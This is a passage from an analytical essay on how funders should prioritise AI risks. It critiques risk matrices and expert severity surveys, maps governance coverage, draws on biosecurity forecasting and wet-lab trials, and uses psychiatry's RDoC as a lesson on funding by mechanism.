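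- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.
- It can rate the smaller of two risks higher.
- Its categories don't contain the information needed to divide a budget well.
- Its inputs are partly subjective, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risks.

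A small invented matrix shows how the second fault arises. It sets thresholds at a yearly probability of 50% and damage of $50 million. A risk below both thresholds is "low", a risk above only one is "medium", and a risk above both is "high".

| Risk | Yearly probability | Damage | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| B | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
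| C | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

The matrix puts B last, although B has the largest expected loss. This happens because the likelier of the three risks do less damage. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that this pattern is quite common, and that a random ranking can then do better than the matrix. AI risk lists also have this pattern, since they put frequent, mostly mild harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, next to rare and terrible ones, such as an engineered pandemic.

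A coarse grid does less damage when the risks differ by factors of thousands. Murray and colleagues describe Wisakanto's method of AI risk assessment as ending in a ten-level matrix. If each band covers a factor of ten, two risks in one cell can differ a hundredfold, but the grid will still separate minor risks from disastrous ones. Cox asks users to be cautious and to explain the judgements behind the ratings. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, goes further and recommends simple quantitative models, which managers check using their own judgement.

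### One measure for three risks

Better scores would not fix the whole problem. Suppose three risks have expected harms of 9, 8 and 7, in units that can be added together, and the budget will buy one measure. The first candidate halves the top risk and so removes 4.5 units. The second acts on a cause common to all three and removes 30% of each:

$$0.3 \times (9 + 8 + 7) = 7.2$$

A budget holder who works down the list will buy the first measure and forgo 2.7 units of risk reduction. If the common cause exists only with probability $q$, and the second measure is useless without it, the second measure still has the higher expected risk reduction when $7.2q > 4.5$, or $q$ is above 62.5%. Two people who agree on all three scores could therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how likely the common cause is, which the scores don't include.

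The better choice also depends on price. Halving both of the top two risks would remove 8.5 units. If the second measure cost as much as that, it would be the worse purchase even if the common cause were certain.

Shared causes are easy to find among AI risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a developer who filters its outputs or protects it from theft may reduce several risks at once. The same measures would do little about inequality or the concentration of power, which come from markets and institutions. Murray and colleagues similarly point out that if one ability of a model opens up a set of pathways to harm, safeguards can concentrate on that ability.

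Someone has to compare several threat models to notice that they share a step. A list arranged by cause could show the shared step with less work, and the EU code's list of sources of risk is a fair start.

Working down a ranking has another weakness, even when the list ranks measures instead of risks. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) compares two popular spending rules, choosing the set of measures with the greatest overall benefit and working down a priority list until the money is gone. The two rules conflict when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated.

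For example, suppose that output filters and customer checks each remove 5 units of risk, but only if attackers use models hosted by AI companies instead of downloading their own. There is a 60% chance that attackers use hosted models. Better backup systems have a 55% chance of removing 5 units, regardless of where attackers get their models. All three cost the same, and the budget covers two.

| Purchase | Average reduction | Chance of no reduction |
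|---|---|---|
| Filters and customer checks | 6.0 | 40% |
| Filters and backup systems | 5.75 | 18% |

Filters and customer checks rank higher because each has the higher average. But a government that wants above all to avoid a catastrophe might reasonably accept an average a quarter of a unit lower to more than halve its chance of buying nothing useful.

### What a panel of experts can rank

According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and spend in proportion to expected harm. Their expert survey is the most thorough attempt at such a ranking for AI. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

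The average scores are almost useless for dividing money because they are so close. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, power centralisation 3.47, and false information 3.44.

The scale also has the compression problem that Cox described. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. In money terms, the panel's "substantial" harm ends at $100 million and its "catastrophic" harm starts at $100 billion, so the second risk's expected loss is at least 500 times as large.

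The probabilities of catastrophe are more informative, and the panel gave them twice. One set assumes that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and the other that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For four of the five risks with the highest average scores, the results allow a comparison of danger with room for improvement:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards | Relative fall |
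|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, is the least dangerous of the four risks and the one where the experts expected safeguards to help most. Saeri and colleagues warn that a larger fall may only mean that the risk started higher. That can't explain this result, because competitive dynamics started lowest. But the experts may have imagined quite different safeguards, and a race between companies could be much harder to slow in practice than they imagined.

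Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures would work, what these would cost or what side effects they might have, so their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than value for money. They suggest a further study to address these questions. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a funder who paid for each category separately could pay twice to stop one scenario.

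The panel's rankings also depended on how the team asked the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when they scored severity. Experts could pick concerns from the whole list but scored severity only in fields they knew, which may explain some of the gap. A funder would still have to decide which ranking to trust.

### Where laws and research agendas put their effort

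Lists are better for checking where effort has already gone. Researchers from the MIT initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to match more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents to the repository's 24 subdomains. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced the enlarged mapping in April. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the mapping uses the documents available on 23 March.

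The most-covered subjects include security weaknesses in AI systems, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency. The least-covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the most-covered subjects are more mature or fit more easily into existing legal concepts.

The map's coverage of risks appears not to match the concerns in the expert survey. Power centralisation was the second most common choice among the experts' top concerns, and the panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards. Yet both are among the five subjects that the fewest documents cover. Finding a mismatch like this requires a common list.

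It is only a lead, though. The archive holds documents written about AI, so a competition law from before the AI boom wouldn't count towards power centralisation, even if a regulator were using it against an AI company. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals. The sorting is also rough. For the pilot version, CSET describes a comparison of five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. "Governance failure" ranked among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises readers to disregard this result because the model misunderstood the category.

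An average can mislead even more than a count. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post from April 2026, scores 21 laws, policies and frameworks against 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average is 0.64, but an average that low doesn't rule out good coverage. If each of the 21 fully covered six risks and ignored the rest, the average would be $6 \times 3 / 29$, or 0.62, and together they might cover all 29 risks. The more useful finding is that economic and social risks scored close to zero in almost every document.

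Officials may also follow the news. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* compares a decade of press coverage with regulatory events and finds that more coverage tends to go with more regulation. The correlation does not show which causes the other, since new laws also generate coverage.

Researchers have tried to rank research areas rather than risks. *Expert Survey* (2025), on priorities in AI reliability and security, multiplies each area's importance by its tractability, both rated out of 5. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.70 out of 25, and testing for hacking ability scored 19.13.

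Including tractability improves on scoring danger alone. But only four people rated the hacking tests. If one of them had rated tractability one point lower, the tests' score would have fallen to 18.0, a drop twice as large as the gap between the two areas. The formula also leaves out how much money an area already receives.

Some philanthropic funders do consider that. Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI, has long described its criteria for choosing causes as importance, tractability and neglectedness. One way to combine the three is to assume that each doubling of the money spent on a problem brings the same amount of progress. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

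$$\frac{\text{importance} \times \text{tractability}}{\text{money already spent}}$$

If one risk is twice as important as another, equally tractable, and already gets ten times the money, an extra dollar spent on it does only a fifth as much good. The organisers of the 2026 summit on existential risk followed the same logic when they asked where extra effort would help. A list can supply the risks to compare, but any estimate of their tractability is a guess until someone has a fairly definite idea of what a grant would change.

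### From a virology test to an epidemic

Threat models can supply that idea in a few areas, and biological weapons are the best example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached certain abilities. These were the experts' median answers:

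| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

Under these safeguards, companies would keep the most advanced AI models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks. The law would require firms that synthesise DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

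Figures in this form can be used directly in budgeting. The safeguards lower the probability by 0.85 percentage points. With at least 100,000 deaths at stake, that is at least 850 expected deaths avoided in the year. If a government were willing to spend, for illustration, $5 million to save a life, it could justify spending more than $4 billion on the safeguards. It could also compare them with spending on road safety or vaccines in the same units. A score of 3.49 out of 5 doesn't allow these calculations.

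The survey is less useful for dividing money between the two kinds of safeguard, because the 0.4% estimate assumes both are in place. The estimates are also conditional forecasts. If AI matches the best virologists, AI is probably also better at many other things. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may come from those other abilities and would remain if companies removed only the virology skill.

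The first condition was met almost at once. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but in April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The survey, taken at face value, then implied a fivefold increase in risk.

A later study tested laboratory work, a step between the exam and the epidemic. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of those with the internet alone finished all three tasks, compared with 5.2%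 of those who also had AI.

Those percentages correspond to about five and four people. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, and the models available in late 2026 are far stronger than those tested. Still, the result surprised nearly everyone. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters beforehand, and the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%.

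Of the 65 forecasters who returned after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together. Before the trial, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. This is a rare case of people converging on a mechanism because of evidence about one of its steps, although they had also seen one another's forecasts, which may have drawn them together even without that evidence.

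The two studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. The earlier experts put the risk of an outbreak at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. The later group, surveyed after AI had done so, gave a baseline estimate of 0.3%. The groups contained different people, companies had added safeguards in the meantime, and the definitions of an outbreak differed slightly. Even so, a funder who had budgeted for 1.5% would have planned for five times the risk that the later group estimated.

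The later study also shows that a single step accounts for only part of the risk. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, roughly double. The risk may rise less than fivefold partly because their definition included laboratory accidents, which don't require any novices. A funder could use the ratio between the two increases to judge how much a safeguard at this step is worth, and anyone who doubts the ratio can propose another trial.

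### Psychiatry's bet on mechanisms

Psychiatry has tried directing money towards mechanisms on a much larger scale. Its standard manuals define disorders by symptoms, so two patients can share a diagnosis for quite different reasons. In 2010, Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), and colleagues argued that such categories "may not capture fundamental underlying mechanisms of dysfunction" (quoted in *Situated Psychopathology*). The institute, the world's largest funder of mental health research, began to promote an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC).

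Under RDoC, researchers study functions such as the response to reward or threat across diagnoses, at levels from genes to behaviour. It is partly a new list, with six broad domains in place of hundreds of disorders. NIMH's leaders hoped that its categories would match the causes of mental illness more closely.

Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, sorted 8,897 NIMH grants from 2003 to 2023, worth $17.7 billion. The share that cut across diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Peer reviewers judge the proposals, but the institute's leaders can influence what researchers propose. Perlis concludes that the emphasis on RDoC had its intended effect. But that yearly average includes several years before RDoC existed, so part of the rise may have other causes.

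That money has had mixed results. Grants for research that cut across diagnoses led to about 2.4 more publications each than other grants (the overall average was 10.7), but had much lower odds of producing a patent. Grants on social processes led to fewer publications and patents. Publication and patent counts don't measure whether patients got better.

So far, there is little evidence that RDoC has helped patients. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) found no approved treatment developed explicitly on RDoC principles. The most promising candidate was aticaprant, a drug for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. Researchers first showed that it reached its target in the brain, then that it increased activity in a reward circuit, then that patients' symptoms improved. A further trial in patients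 with depression confirmed the early signs of benefit. In March 2025, the developer stopped the large final trial because the drug wasn't working well enough.

Magaraggia and colleagues put much of the blame on the switch back to old categories, because the final trial recruited people by their diagnosis of depression and judged the drug mainly on a general depression scale. That is plausible, but a similar drug, navacaprant, also failed to show a significant benefit in a final trial that measured anhedonia as an important secondary outcome. The mechanism may matter less to patients than the early studies suggested.

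The approach did bring gains. NIMH designed its programme of small, quick trials to abandon any drug that failed to reach its target, before anyone paid for a large study. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* credits RDoC with enabling new ways of doing research, such as studying one feature across several disorders.

Critics object that the shift may have displaced other research. Zimmerman, in *How NIMH policy effects research*, cites a Nature analysis that found the number of clinical trials NIMH funded fell by 45% between 2009 and 2015. The timing fits RDoC but doesn't prove that RDoC caused the drop. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* reviews the complaint that RDoC paid too little attention to poverty and other social causes. Five of RDoC's seven levels of analysis are biological. *RDoC more than a decade later* argues that the way Insel presented the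 framework harmed its reputation.

NIMH's experience counts against the hope that funding by mechanism produces results quickly, though fifteen years is not long for drug development and nobody knows what the same money would have achieved under the old categories. Its leaders redirected money towards mechanisms that researchers still had to find. Cyberattacks are different, because investigators have reconstructed the steps of thousands of them. Loss of control is more like psychiatry. A funder who put everything into one theory of how AI systems come to deceive people would be taking the same risk as NIMH with less evidence, and might neglect measures that work whichever theory is right.

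### How far to spread the money

Uncertainty about mechanisms is not by itself a reason to spread money across several of them, though it is often taken as one. If each dollar does as much good as the last, a funder does the most good on average by spending everything on the most promising mechanism, however unsure they are. The argument for spreading money needs another premise, most commonly diminishing returns.

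Suppose a catastrophe would come about by one of two mechanisms, the first with probability $p$, and that the benefit of spending a share $x$ of the budget on the right one grows with the square root of $x$. The funder wants to maximise

$$p\sqrt{x} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-x}$$

which happens when

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

At $p = 0.6$, the first mechanism should get 69% of the money and the second 31%. This split does 20% more good on average than backing the first alone. At $p = 0.9$, the second should get only about 1%. So splitting the money makes most sense when the funder has little idea which mechanism is right, as with loss of control, and much less when the evidence clearly favours one.

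Two other reasons for spreading money don't depend on the square root. A funder who fears the worst outcome more than a poor average will want measures that don't all fail together, like the filters and backup systems. Small early grants can also produce information. Active Site's trial shifted estimates of a whole pathway by testing one step, and a funder who had supported similar trials for several pathways could use the results to decide where to move the larger sums.

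Spreading money and effort across many mechanisms has a drawback when projects need a minimum size. Half the staff required to build a realistic simulated network may produce nothing useful, and ten underfunded teams can do less than three well-funded ones. A small funder may do better to fund work on one neglected mechanism and let other funders cover the rest, provided that they tell one another what they are supporting.

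Funders should also divide money among mechanisms rather than list entries. Suppose four of a list's six entries depend on AI systems having the wrong goals. Dividing the budget equally among the entries would give that one cause two thirds of the money, and an author who split it into more entries would raise its share further. Splitting a category also makes people judge it more probable, so a funder who uses both the length of a list and its ratings could count the same bias twice.

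As with evaluations, a broad list can help a funder choose subjects, and rough threat models can help the funder choose measures. Where nobody can write a credible chain of events, as with many social harms, the funder can pay for research into the mechanism and for measures that help along many routes. In the blackout example, backup power for hospitals protects patients however the attackers got in, including by routes no analyst has described. It does nothing against gradual disempowerment, which would need different measures and probably a different funder.
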